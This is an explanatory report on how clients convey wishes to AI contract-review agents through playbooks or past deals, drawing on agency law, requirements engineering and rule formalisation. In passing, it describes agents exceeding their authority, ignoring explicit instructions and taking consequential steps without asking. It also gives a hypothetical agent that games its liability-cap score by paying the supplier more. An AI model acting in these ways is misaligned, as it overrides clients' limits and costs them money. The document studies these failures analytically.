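# Written Checklists and Learned Judgment as Ways of Telling an AI Agent What a Client Wants

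## Clients, agents and the two ways of passing on instructions

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone by taking actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal. Lawyers use the same terms for people, so when an employee signs contracts for a company, the employee is the agent and the company is the principal. A principal can convey its wishes in two broad ways. It can write them down beforehand, at the extreme as a checklist of separate yes-or-no conditions. Or it can let the agent infer them from earlier decisions, corrections to the agent's drafts and feedback on finished work.

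Either way, the client usually leaves out some of what it wants, and the agent has to fill in the rest. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people delegate through short, loose requests such as "fix a piece of code", and so give the agent a good deal of discretion.

Contract review, in which someone checks a draft contract for one of the parties, uses both methods. Many companies keep a playbook of written rules that list the terms they prefer, tolerate and refuse. They also have years of signed contracts, which record what they agreed to. Software firms now sell AI agents that work from either source.

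### How a review goes

Suppose a company wants to buy software, and the supplier sends its usual contract. The supplier's lawyers wrote it, so it probably favours the supplier. A reviewer for the buyer, who may be a lawyer, a purchasing manager or an AI agent, compares each clause with what the client wants. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of automated review of non-disclosure agreements (contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret), lists what the reviewer must settle: what the language means, which role the client has in the deal, whether a safeguard is present or missing, and whether the clause breaks the client's policy. The client's role matters because a low limit on the supplier's liability helps the supplier at its customer's expense.

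The reviewer then accepts the clause, refuses it or escalates it. A reviewer who refuses a clause usually redlines it, which means marking a proposed change in the text so that the other side can see what would be deleted and added. A reviewer who escalates it passes the decision back to the client or to a more senior person. The marked draft returns to the supplier, whose lawyers answer with their own redlines, and the exchange continues until both sides sign or one gives up.

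Law Insider's *Why AI Pilots Fail*, an article from a vendor of contract software, distinguishes checking a company's own template from checking a draft written by someone else's lawyer. A tool can insist on exact wording in the company's template. Almost nothing in the outside draft will match that wording, so the tool has to judge whether the substance falls within the permitted range.

AI agents follow much the same routine. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, announced an agent for Microsoft's word processor that reviews a contract clause by clause against a playbook, flags provisions that do not conform and recommends edits. A fixed algorithm inserts the changes into the document, so the language model does not have to generate every revision directly. A human approves the result. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal*, the documentation for a related set of features, describes all output as advisory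 and tells users to review it.

### One entry in a playbook

An invented example, used from here on, shows what a playbook entry contains. A company buys software for $500,000 a year. The supplier wants a cap on its liability, which is a ceiling on the total it would have to pay the company if something went wrong. The company's lawyers have written this entry:

| Part of the entry | What the invented company wrote |
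|---|---|
| Standard position | A cap no lower than 24 months' fees, here $1,000,000 |
| Fallback position | A cap no lower than 12 months' fees, here $500,000 |
| Escalation | Any cap below 12 months' fees goes to a lawyer at the company |
| Non-negotiable | Data breaches never fall under the cap |
| Guidance | Ask for 24 months first; move towards 12 only if the supplier refuses |
| May the clause be absent? | Yes |

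The last row reflects the customer's interests. If the contract contains no cap, the supplier's liability has no contractual limit, which suits the customer. Some other clauses create a risk when they are missing. Harvey's *Managing Playbooks*, a help page from a company that sells AI software to lawyers, describes a checkbox for marking this difference. It gives confidentiality as an example of a clause that a contract typically must contain, and publicity as one that can be missing without anyone needing to act.

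The order in which a reviewer applies the parts also matters. Harvey's software looks for refused terms first and fails the clause if it finds one. Otherwise, it compares the clause with the remaining positions. It marks a clause acceptable if it is closest to the standard position, as needing review if it is closest to a fallback, and unacceptable if it is close to neither. Legora, a competitor, has a similar rule. According to Bolin's *Playbooks*, when a clause fits several positions, Legora's software goes by the least favourable one. So if the supplier offered the invented company a generous cap of 24 months' fees but applied it to data breaches, the clause would fail in both systems.

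The client decides separately how much authority to give the agent over a fallback. The invented company lets its agent accept a 12-month cap without asking anyone. Under Harvey's guide for reviewers, a lawyer looks at every clause that matches only a fallback.

Vendors and publishers divide up the entry somewhat differently. Legora allows up to three ranked fallbacks and recommends defining each by its difference from the one above. In Bolin's worked example, the starting position is that confidentiality lasts at least five years after the agreement ends and that trade secrets stay protected indefinitely. The first fallback reduces the five years to three. The second permits two years and a finite term for trade secrets. Common Paper's *Managing Playbooks*, written for users of another review tool, recommends phrasing positions with the words accept, reject, counterpropose and needs review,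 and lets the client name the person who should receive an escalated clause. Thomson Reuters' *Create a playbook* includes an option to prohibit a type of clause. Bloomberg Law also recommends that the playbook explain the reasons behind each position, so that a negotiator who is not a lawyer can argue for it, and state when walking away from the deal is acceptable.

The invented entry is realistic, if ambitious. Limitation of liability was the most negotiated term in World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024), a survey of 937 organisations. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) gives some indication of what parties agree to. It covers 16,140 signed agreements of several kinds, but all started from Common Paper's standard forms, so it does not describe the whole market. Among its contracts for online software, 99% set the cap as a multiple of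 fees, and 96% set it at one times fees. If those are a year's fees, the usual cap equals the invented company's fallback position and is half its standard position.

Data breaches will be harder still. Only 3.8% of the 2026 contracts gave privacy and security breaches a separate, higher cap. Another 10.2% had no limit on some category of claim, up from 1.1% a year earlier, but this was usually for extreme cases such as fraud and gross negligence. An agent negotiating for this company should expect to use the lower rows of the table often.

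### Working from past contracts and edits

Without the playbook, the company still has a folder of signed software contracts, the drafts that led to them with every redline visible, and perhaps its lawyers' comments on earlier AI reviews. A model can search this material for clauses like the one it is reviewing and see what the company did. If most of the signed contracts have a cap of 12 months' fees and none puts data breaches under the cap, the model can conclude that the company accepts such a cap but refuses to let it cover data breaches. This conclusion is an inferred preference, which is a preference that someone attributes to the principal based on its choices, edits or feedback. The decisions that follow are learned judgment, because they rest on patterns in examples or in the model's general training rather than on a rule written for the case.

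The three kinds of material carry different information. A signed contract records the terms on which a negotiation ended. A redline records the changes one reviewer wanted at the time, whether or not the other side agreed. Feedback records what somebody thought of the agent's own work.

Harvey's *Contract Review Agents That Turn Past Deals Into Better Outcomes* (2026) describes how a commercial product of this type works. It is the company's own account and contains no measurements. The legal team supplies signed contracts along with any guidelines and playbooks it has. The agent then interviews the team about things nobody wrote down, such as which clauses always go to a superior or how the acceptable cap changes with the size of the deal. During a review, the agent searches a bank of past contracts and shows the counterparty's proposal next to terms the team has accepted before, with citations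 to the originals. It also remembers individual lawyers' habits, such as preferring to make few changes to the other side's text.

### Between a checklist and judgment

Most working systems fall somewhere between a checklist and unaided judgment. Harvey's interview does too, since the answers are a kind of instruction.

Written rules vary in how much they leave to the reader's judgment. In *What Is an AI Contract Playbook?*, Japonas describes two ways lawyers write playbooks. Some write prose, as a senior partner might coach a junior, explaining how they like to negotiate, why, and what to watch for, while others write something closer to a flowchart, in which a cap above some figure triggers a set response. The invented entry is mostly a flowchart, but its guidance row leaves the agent to decide when the supplier has really refused.

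Even a strict rule usually needs interpretation when it is applied to wording someone else wrote. By default, Legora's software checks whether a clause has the same material meaning as the position in the playbook, and a client who needs exact words must specify that. Harvey's software uses the position a clause "most closely matches". A language model makes the comparison, and no rule in the playbook defines how close the match must be. Bolin, however, advises authors to break a rule into separate conditions and to avoid words like "generally" and "where appropriate", which makes the text more like a checklist again.

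Written rules can also be derived from past agreements. Thomson Reuters' *Create a custom playbook from a contract* explains how to generate them from an existing agreement, and Microsoft lists drafting a playbook from a set of precedents among its features. Harvey's agents compare completed deals with their current standards and recommend changes. In the company's example, if the team accepted a term in all of its last five non-disclosure agreements but the agent keeps flagging it, the agent proposes a new standard for the team to review. Once a lawyer approves the proposal, the pattern becomes a written rule, and someone reading the playbook a year later may not know that the rule was inferred from past deals.

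### Faithful delegation

This report compares the methods by the standard of faithful delegation, which means that the agent does what the client would approve of if the client knew the case, within the authority the client has given. This approval is hypothetical because the client normally has not read the draft, so the standard depends on what the client would say after seeing the clause and the circumstances.

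The part about authority comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain that under American law, an agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told it to do and what it "reasonably understands" to be necessary for doing it. Their example is a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. The principal hasn't named a courier, so the agent may choose one. Paying $95 for a private service when the post office charges $75 is probably fine if the agent has reason to doubt the post office. Spending $150 is not, and a human agent might have to cover the extra $50. Riedl and Desai add that software differs from a human agent in that it does not consent to the relationship and is not disciplined by the threat of having to pay.

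An agent can exceed its authority even when its client would approve of the result. Suppose the supplier offers the invented company a cap of nine months' fees, and the AI agent accepts. The company needs the software badly enough that it would have said yes, but the agent has still failed, because it had no authority to accept a cap that low. Mittal and colleagues cite a similar finding by Pochampally and colleagues that users often regretted an agent's overstepping its authorisation even when they rated the final result a success. An agent can also stay within its limits and get a result its client would be unlikely to approve of, for example by offering 12 months in the first round to a supplier that would have agreed to 24.

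When delegation fails, the fault can lie in three places.

*The client never expressed the wish.* Suppose the software will run the company's payroll, for which the company would want a far higher cap. The playbook doesn't cover this, and the company has never bought payroll software, so its past contracts don't show it either. An agent that accepts a cap of 12 months' fees has followed all the guidance it had.

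*The client expressed the wish, and the agent misread it.* The company wrote "12 months' fees" and meant a full year's fees, so that the cap would be $500,000 from the first day. The agent took the phrase to mean the fees paid over the previous 12 months and accepted a clause that set the cap that way. If the company pays monthly and the software fails in the second month, after one payment, the cap is about $42,000.

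*The agent understood the client's wish but misapplied it.* For example, it knows that data breaches must stay outside the liability cap and finds nothing wrong in the liability clause, but misses a sentence in an annex that puts them back under the cap. Misunderstanding the supplier's text is also this kind of failure, because the agent still understood the client's instruction. Microsoft lists this among the known failures of its own product, which may miss relevant clauses or misapply the playbook in long or complex documents.

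There is no sharp line between a wish the client didn't express and one the agent misread. Perhaps "12 months' fees" was too loose, and the lawyer who wrote it is at fault. The legal idea of reasonable understanding offers a rough test. If a sensible agent could have worked out what the client meant from the client's words and the ordinary background of the deal, then the actual agent misread them. It is easier to tell a misreading from a misapplication when the agent leaves a record of its plan. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorted failed runs of AI agents by cause and looked at whether the plan itself was right. A wrong plan meant that the agent had misunderstood the user's goal, and a departure from a right plan meant that it had failed to follow through.

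Their counts suggest that all three failures occur in practice, in proportions that depend heavily on the job. For each run, the researchers labelled the first error the agent did not recover from. Of 39 failed runs in a simulated retail help desk, 13 came down to missing information about what the user wanted, 6 to a misunderstood goal and 8 to ignored instructions or plans. The other 12 had causes such as misread tool output. Of 44 failed runs on web and file tasks, none came down to missing information about what the user wanted. The help-desk agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the proportions are weak evidence about current systems. Neither task was contract review.

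Users also report that agents ignore instructions. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 accounts of delegation failures in Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in coding and in running language models. In 13.0% of these accounts, the agent disregarded an explicit instruction. In 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have proceeded. People post about what annoys them, so these percentages are not failure rates. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice. Ignoring the sentence in the annex would be one of these hard-to-notice failures, since the company may not read it again until after a breach.

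## What a written instruction must contain

Under the invented company's playbook, an agent may accept a liability cap of 12 months' fees but nothing lower. An agent could apply that rule correctly and still leave the company badly exposed, because the rule does not include the company's reason for the cap. Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, have studied this gap between an instruction and its purpose for decades. They judge an instruction by whether following it would produce the result the client wants, given the client's situation.

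### A test for specifications

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the test its standard form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The test uses three kinds of statement. A requirement (R) describes how the client wants the world to be. Domain knowledge (K) consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the system does. A specification (S) describes what the system must do, in terms of things it can observe and control. The specification is adequate if K and S together prove R, written K, S ⊢ R.

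The lift example in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) shows why K matters. The customer wants the lift to stop at the right floor, but the software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor near each floor. The lift keeps rising for 8 inches after the motor stops, and the sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the lift within a quarter of an inch of the floor. If the software waited until the lift was level, the lift would stop 8 inches too high, even if the programmer had made no coding error.

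In *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, Jureta (2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's full list of conditions, which is demanding. The client must have accepted every requirement, and the requirements together must express everything the client wants from the project. Someone must have checked that the domain knowledge is true. The specification must not constrain anything outside the system, refer to the future, or contradict the domain knowledge.

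These conditions exclude some instructions that look sensible. "The contract shall contain a cap of 24 months' fees" is not a specification for an agent, because the supplier has to agree to the cap. The agent controls only its own redlines, acceptances and escalations, so the instruction has to be about those. "Accept a low cap if the supplier will be reliable" is also excluded, because it depends on how the supplier behaves in the future.

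The ban on contradictions has both a practical and a technical purpose. Suppose a playbook required the agent to return every draft within one day, but also to hold any draft with a low cap until a lawyer cleared it, and the lawyers take three days. No agent could obey both rules when a draft with a low cap arrived. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so without the ban this playbook would pass the test for any requirement.

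### The liability cap under the test

Suppose the invented company's finance director decides that the company can absorb a loss of at most $0.5 million if a supplier fails. R then requires the uninsured loss, meaning what remains after the insurer and the supplier have paid, to stay at or below $0.5 million. K contains three facts: the largest plausible loss is $4 million, the company's insurance pays $3 million of it, and the fees are about $500,000 a year. S is the playbook's rule that the agent accepts no cap below 12 months' fees.

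With a 12-month cap, the supplier pays $0.5 million and the insurer pays $3 million. That leaves $0.5 million for the company to pay, so the rule meets R with no margin. If "about $500,000" turned out to mean $480,000, the company would be $20,000 over its limit.

Now suppose the company also buys a scheduling tool for $50,000 a year and runs its warehouse on it, so a failure could still cost $4 million. The supplier offers 24 months' fees, which is the playbook's standard position, and the agent accepts. If the tool fails, the company recovers $0.1 million from the supplier and bears $0.9 million itself, so the contract doesn't meet the company's requirement even though it passed the checklist.

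| Annual fees | Uninsured loss with a 12-month cap | Uninsured loss with a 24-month cap |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0.5 million | None |
| $250,000 | $0.75 million | $0.5 million |
| $50,000 | $0.95 million | $0.9 million |

The problem is that R is in dollars and S is in months of fees. The company needs $0.5 million from the supplier whatever it pays for the software, and at $50,000 a year that is ten years' fees. A better rule would set the minimum at 12 months' fees or $500,000, whichever is greater. Few suppliers would agree to a cap of ten times their annual fees, since the usual cap in Common Paper's benchmark was one times fees. The agent would therefore have to escalate, so someone at the company would learn about the $0.9 million and could buy more insurance, look for another supplier or knowingly take the risk.

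Even for the $500,000 contract, the proof depends on unstated assumptions. It assumes that the supplier has the money to pay, that the contract allows the company to recover this kind of loss, including any lost profits, and that the insurer will pay in full even though the supplier is paying too. Jackson insists that R follow from the other statements "with no further knowledge of the environment", so all of these assumptions belong in K, where someone can check them.

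The test also doesn't rank the specifications that pass it. For the $500,000 contract, caps of 12 and 24 months both satisfy R, but the company prefers 24. Jureta points out that the original version treats every passing specification as equally good. He describes a variant that divides requirements into mandatory and optional, and selects a specification that meets all the mandatory requirements and that no other specification beats on the optional ones. A playbook's fallback position works like a mandatory requirement, and its standard position like an optional one.

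AI adds another difficulty, because the test assumes that the system will do what S describes. A programmer can usually ensure this in ordinary software, but a language model follows its instructions only most of the time. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies and found that writing specifications was one of the most common difficulties in building systems that learn from data.

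### How specifications go wrong

The phrase "12 months' fees", described earlier, can mean a full year's fees or the fees paid so far, and in the second month of the contract the two readings differ by about $458,000. Jackson warns that even everyday nouns can be ambiguous. Airline staff talk about flights all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one. He recommends choosing a few terms that people can recognise reliably and defining the others from them, so a playbook might define fees as the amounts on the order form for a full year. An acceptance test, which is a sample case with the right answer attached, then shows whether the definition works. If two lawyers disagree about the size of the cap when the software fails in month two, they have found an ambiguity before the agent encounters it.

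Clients also leave things out altogether, as the invented company did with payroll software. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, cites a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were among the problems respondents reported most often. Scenarios help find these gaps. A lawyer and the payroll manager might imagine the software failing two days before payday, list who would lose what, and check whether any rule in the playbook covers such a failure.

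Some omissions are harder to find because the expert doesn't realize they know the missing information. The company's senior lawyer might always accept a low cap from a supplier that the company could replace within a week, without ever having thought of this as a rule. An analyst can uncover such a rule through an elicitation interview, which questions the expert about how the work gets done. "When did you last go below 12 months, and why?" is a better question than "What are your rules?" Burkin cites a review that found structured interviews among the most effective ways of gathering requirements, but adds that people can't consciously access some of what they know about how to do a job. To uncover that knowledge, analysts watch people work or show them a prototype. A trial redline would serve as a prototype here, since the lawyer may see at once that it is wrong.

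A specification can be clear and complete and still fail because something in K is false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up. The designers assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake could come off when the driver doesn't intend to move. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar mistake may explain a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane was moving along the runway, which isn't true when the plane is skimming over water.

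Obstacle analysis is the technique for catching such errors. The analyst supposes that an assumption is false and works backwards through the possible causes until they are specific enough for an expert to judge how likely and how serious they are. For "the insurance pays $3 million", the causes might include a lapsed policy, an earlier claim that used up the year's limit, and an exclusion for software failures, all of which the company can look up in an afternoon.

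Rules from different departments tend to conflict. The company's lawyers want at least one attempt at 24 months, while its purchasing managers want small contracts signed within a week. An agent given both rules has to side with one department, which nobody authorised it to do. The people concerned need to negotiate a solution before the agent starts. Burkin lists the possible outcomes: they can choose one rule, weaken one or both, or restrict each to the cases where it matters most. Here the company might put speed first whenever a failure could cost less than $0.5 million, since R would hold even if the supplier paid nothing.

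Finally, a rule can become outdated. Suppose the company renews its insurance and the new policy pays only $2 million. To meet R, the company now needs $1.5 million from the supplier, or 36 months' fees on the $500,000 contract, so even the standard position is too low. Nothing in the playbook entry would alert anyone to the problem. The usual protection is traceability, which means linking every rule to the reasons for it. If the entry cited the insurance policy, whoever renewed the policy could search for the rules that depended on it. Following Bloomberg Law's advice to record the reason behind each position would also make this possible.

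How much effort all this deserves is less certain than requirements engineers once thought. Boehm and Basili made a much-quoted estimate that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during early design. But Burkin also cites Menzies and colleagues, who analysed 171 software projects and mostly found no significant increase in the time needed for late fixes. Burkin thinks the increase is probably largest when the error has become embedded in something hard to change, such as a contract. That seems right for the liability cap, because once both sides have signed, the company can correct it only if the supplier agrees.

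### Specification overfitting

The $50,000 contract went wrong although nobody was trying to exploit the rule. Pressure to score well on a rule makes such failures worse. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses "specification overfitting" for cases where a system focuses on a specified measure at the expense of the broader requirement or its main task. The paper builds on Jackson's distinction. Fairness, for example, is a requirement that nobody can measure directly, so developers choose a metric that captures part of it and then try to improve the system's score on that metric.

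Suppose the invented company also lets its agent negotiate the price, and rates it by the share of contracts that reach the standard position on liability. The agent raises its score by offering the supplier an extra $100,000 a year in exchange for a 24-month cap. But on a $500,000 contract, the 12-month cap already met the finance director's requirement, so the company is paying $100,000 a year for protection it didn't need. Developers who train models against rubrics have the same problem on a much larger scale.

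One defence is to keep monitoring what the measure leaves out, such as the price. Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured some additional property of an AI system, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve that measure, and in 48 they examined how this affected other measures. But 59 of the 74 papers did not recommend how developers should use the measure. Roth and colleagues find a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act. They argue that the Act assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has a metric that captures it accurately and that adjusting a system to satisfy the metric does no harm elsewhere. Someone who writes a playbook and then grades an agent by it makes both assumptions too.

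In an extreme version of this worry, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) made an early attempt to treat this as a requirements problem in *Superintelligence Safety*, and believed they were the first to do so. They considered writing the requirements in formal logic to avoid ambiguity, but noted that someone would still have to tie the symbols to real things, including what counts as a paperclip. They also thought the theory needed extending, because Zave and Jackson's test concerns the client's goals, and a superintelligent system might form its own goals and change them while running. The original test is enough to show what went wrong in the far milder case of a contract agent that gives up too much for a cap.

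### What models do with unstated requirements

The playbook will omit some requirements however carefully it is written, so results depend heavily on how an agent handles the gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, from existing prompts, a language model's brainstorming and errors in earlier outputs. At least one of three human annotators considered each requirement important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 and omitted the rest. Scripts and language models then checked the outputs against all 20, and the language models' verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

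Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced how often models satisfied it by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, models still satisfied the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of requirement. The figure was 70.7% for matters of format, such as beginning with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. A contract playbook consists mostly of conditional requirements. The invented entry's escalation row, for instance, applies only when a cap falls below 12 months' fees.

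Performance on unstated requirements was also less stable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt contained, performance varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Across model updates, performance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. A client who relied on the old behaviour without asking for it would have had no test to detect the change.

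Stating every requirement also caused problems, because models satisfied a smaller share of them when the prompt contained more. Models satisfied 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained one. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o satisfied 85.0% and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, satisfied 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but models also satisfied others less often without any obvious conflict. Existing tools for rewriting prompts didn't help consistently. Yang and colleagues did better with two methods that checked the individual requirements, which raised accuracy by 4.8% on average. One of them searched for the requirements worth stating and dropped the rest, which shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

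Developers don't seem to be good at choosing which requirements to state. Models satisfied 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even without being told them, so much of what developers had written was redundant.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better both at guessing and at following long lists. But the results may overstate how well models guess what a client wants, because many users of a travel adviser or a shop would share these requirements. A wish peculiar to one client, such as a loss limit of $0.5 million, should be much harder to guess.

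### Whether better agents need better instructions

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that the more capable AI becomes at producing software, the more its users depend on correct, complete and verifiable specifications written by people. If models can already fill many gaps and are improving, a client might instead expect to write less over time.

Sirqueira and Faciroli start from the software engineer Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental difficulty, such as the labour of writing code, and essential difficulty, which comes from the problem the software has to solve. AI reduces the accidental difficulty, so a larger share of failures comes from mistakes in deciding what to build. A human programmer who notices that two requirements conflict may stop and ask, whereas a model may choose one interpretation and continue. If the same model also writes the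 tests and documentation, they will repeat any misreading in the code, and the software will pass its tests. They use "specification overfitting" for software that satisfies its specification but not the need behind it. This is broader than Roth and colleagues' usage and would cover the $50,000 contract.

Sirqueira and Faciroli's argument is mostly conceptual, and their evidence supports less than they claim. In one experiment they cite, on regulatory compliance, GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it saw a whole paragraph instead of an isolated sentence. This shows that context helps, but not that a client has to write it down as a specification, since giving the agent access to existing documents might work just as well. They also claim that language models do not infer an organisation's implicit objectives. That is hard to reconcile with how often the models Yang and colleagues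 tested met requirements nobody had stated. The reasoning model, o3-mini, did so in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. If this trend continues, any single task should need less written detail.

Volume is one of two considerations that still favour the paradox. Suppose an agent reviews 50 contracts a year and fills a gap wrongly in 10% of them, producing five bad contracts. A better agent errs in 2%, so the company trusts it with 1,000 contracts and ends up with 20 bad ones. A single correction to the playbook would now prevent more harm than before, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

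However capable a model is, it can't deduce from a supplier's draft that the company's insurer pays $3 million or that the finance director will tolerate a loss of $0.5 million. Somebody has to supply those facts or give the agent access to the files that contain them.

But these facts belong to R and K, and the paradox is much more convincing for those than for S. An agent that knew the company's loss limit, its insurance and the likely cost of a warehouse failure could work out that the scheduling contract needs a $500,000 cap, without a rule about months of fees. As agents improve, clients may be able to write fewer detailed rules if they explain more explicitly what they want and what their circumstances are.

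Relying on R and K has two drawbacks. Anyone can check whether a cap reaches 12 months' fees, but checking an agent's estimate that a failure would cost $4 million requires redoing it. An agent that rejects a cap the playbook allows is also departing from an instruction, and needs authority to do so. The invented company should probably keep the rule, write the reason beside it, and have the agent escalate any contract that satisfies the rule but not the reason.

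## Turning a playbook into rules a computer can run

Once the invented company is satisfied with its playbook entry, it could give the text to a language model and ask whether a contract complies. Or it could translate the entry into a formula that a program evaluates, so that the same facts always lead to the same decision. Computer scientists tried the second approach on statutes long before language models existed and ran into problems that people who write playbooks still face.

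### Writing law as logic

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London set out to translate the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that the Act suited the experiment because it consists largely of definitions and was too new to have any case law.

Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions, in the form "A if B and C". Under a simplified version of the first rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from a rule that would make him one. It tries to establish each condition using other rules, and asks the user when there are none. In the sample session, the user enters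 that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. After more questions about William, the program confirms that Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The user can type "why" to see what a question is for and "how" to see the rules behind an answer.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The whole Act came to about 500 rules, and the group got about 150 of them running on a small computer. Later sections of the Act kept forcing the group to revise earlier rules. At first the program treated being someone's parent as a permanent fact. But the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, and a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so the program needed a date for parenthood and the group had to change every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues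 saw no alternative to this trial and error. Nobody can prove that the rules capture the Act in the way a program can prove that a conclusion follows from the rules.

Missing information caused a subtler problem. The program treated anything it couldn't prove as false, which works well for exceptions: if nothing shows that an exception applies to Peter, it probably doesn't. But the Act also presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country qualifies for citizenship unless someone shows otherwise. When the parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either was a citizen, so a straightforward rule would treat both as non-citizens and deny the baby citizenship, contrary to the Act. Contract reviewers face the same difficulty when a playbook requires a safeguard, because failing to find the safeguard doesn't prove that the contract lacks it.

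### Words with unsettled edges

Some of the Act's conditions, such as being of good character, have no definition. The program assumed that these conditions held and included the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why logic can't remove this problem. He imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. General words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Hart writes that "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so someone has to decide that roller skates are vehicles before anyone can deduce that they are forbidden.

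A list of features does not solve this. Hart describes a judge who decides that a vehicle is anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. This judge would have to ban a child's electric car and allow bicycles, whatever the rule was for. Hart thought that people should settle debatable cases by considering the rule's aims. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller went further and insisted that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome. Fuller's counterexample was a working army truck that residents want to put in the park as a war memorial. For contract review, Hart's more moderate view seems the better guide. A cap of three months' fees is clearly below 12 months' fees, but a playbook will have debatable cases too. For example, if a supplier promises to "use reasonable efforts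 to label sensitive documents", it is unclear whether the contract requires labels.

The Imperial College program had to leave such questions to its user, but a language model can answer them. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a word central to an insurance case. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described the sled but left out a regional meaning, a type of knitted hat. A model can therefore choose one meaning of a word when the client intended another.

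Similar projects followed the British one, mostly in Europe, according to Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*. But *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that existing legal reasoning systems commonly need people to write every rule by hand and experts to maintain the rules, and are not connected to ordinary documents. Newer designs reduce this labour by using a language model to handle the text, while a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, handles the reasoning. Amazon already offers a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which *VERAFI* (2025) cites as a practical use of translating written policies into logic.

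### From policy text to formula

*PolicyGuard* applies this division of labour to a company's playbook for non-disclosure agreements. Its developers at Fujitsu give a sanitised example of a policy on what counts as confidential information. If an agreement protects everything the other side discloses, the recipient has to guard routine remarks as carefully as real secrets. The policy therefore requires agreements to protect written information only if it is marked "confidential", and spoken information only if it is confirmed in writing.

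The system first turns each part of the policy into a rulecard, a structured note that records the issue, the company's position and the condition that counts as a breach. It then tightens the card by rewriting it to describe the effect the company objects to, not just the policy's wording. For instance, a "legend" now counts as a marking, and a written summary counts as confirmation. The tightening here also added a case missing from the original card, an agreement that expressly waives marking. The company would probably object to that too, but the written rule now includes an inference about what the client wants.

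Next, the system breaks the condition into five small facts about the agreement:

- W: its definition of confidential information includes written information.
- M: it requires the discloser to mark written information.
- O: its definition includes spoken information.
- C: it requires written confirmation of spoken information.
- V: it waives marking altogether.

The agreement breaks the rule if this formula is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

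(W ∧ ¬M) ∨ (O ∧ ¬C) ∨ V

For each fact, the system writes a true-or-false question that a language model can answer from the contract. It then tests the whole rule on a passage written to break it. If the rule doesn't flag the violation, a language model repairs the question or the formula.

During a review, the system retrieves the relevant clauses, and the language model answers the questions and cites its evidence. A solver called Z3, rather than the language model, then determines whether the agreement complies by evaluating the formula. Suppose an agreement protects documents marked "confidential" and anything said in meetings, but doesn't require anyone to confirm the spoken information in writing. W, M and O are true, while C and V are false. The first bracket is false but the second is true, so the system flags the agreement.

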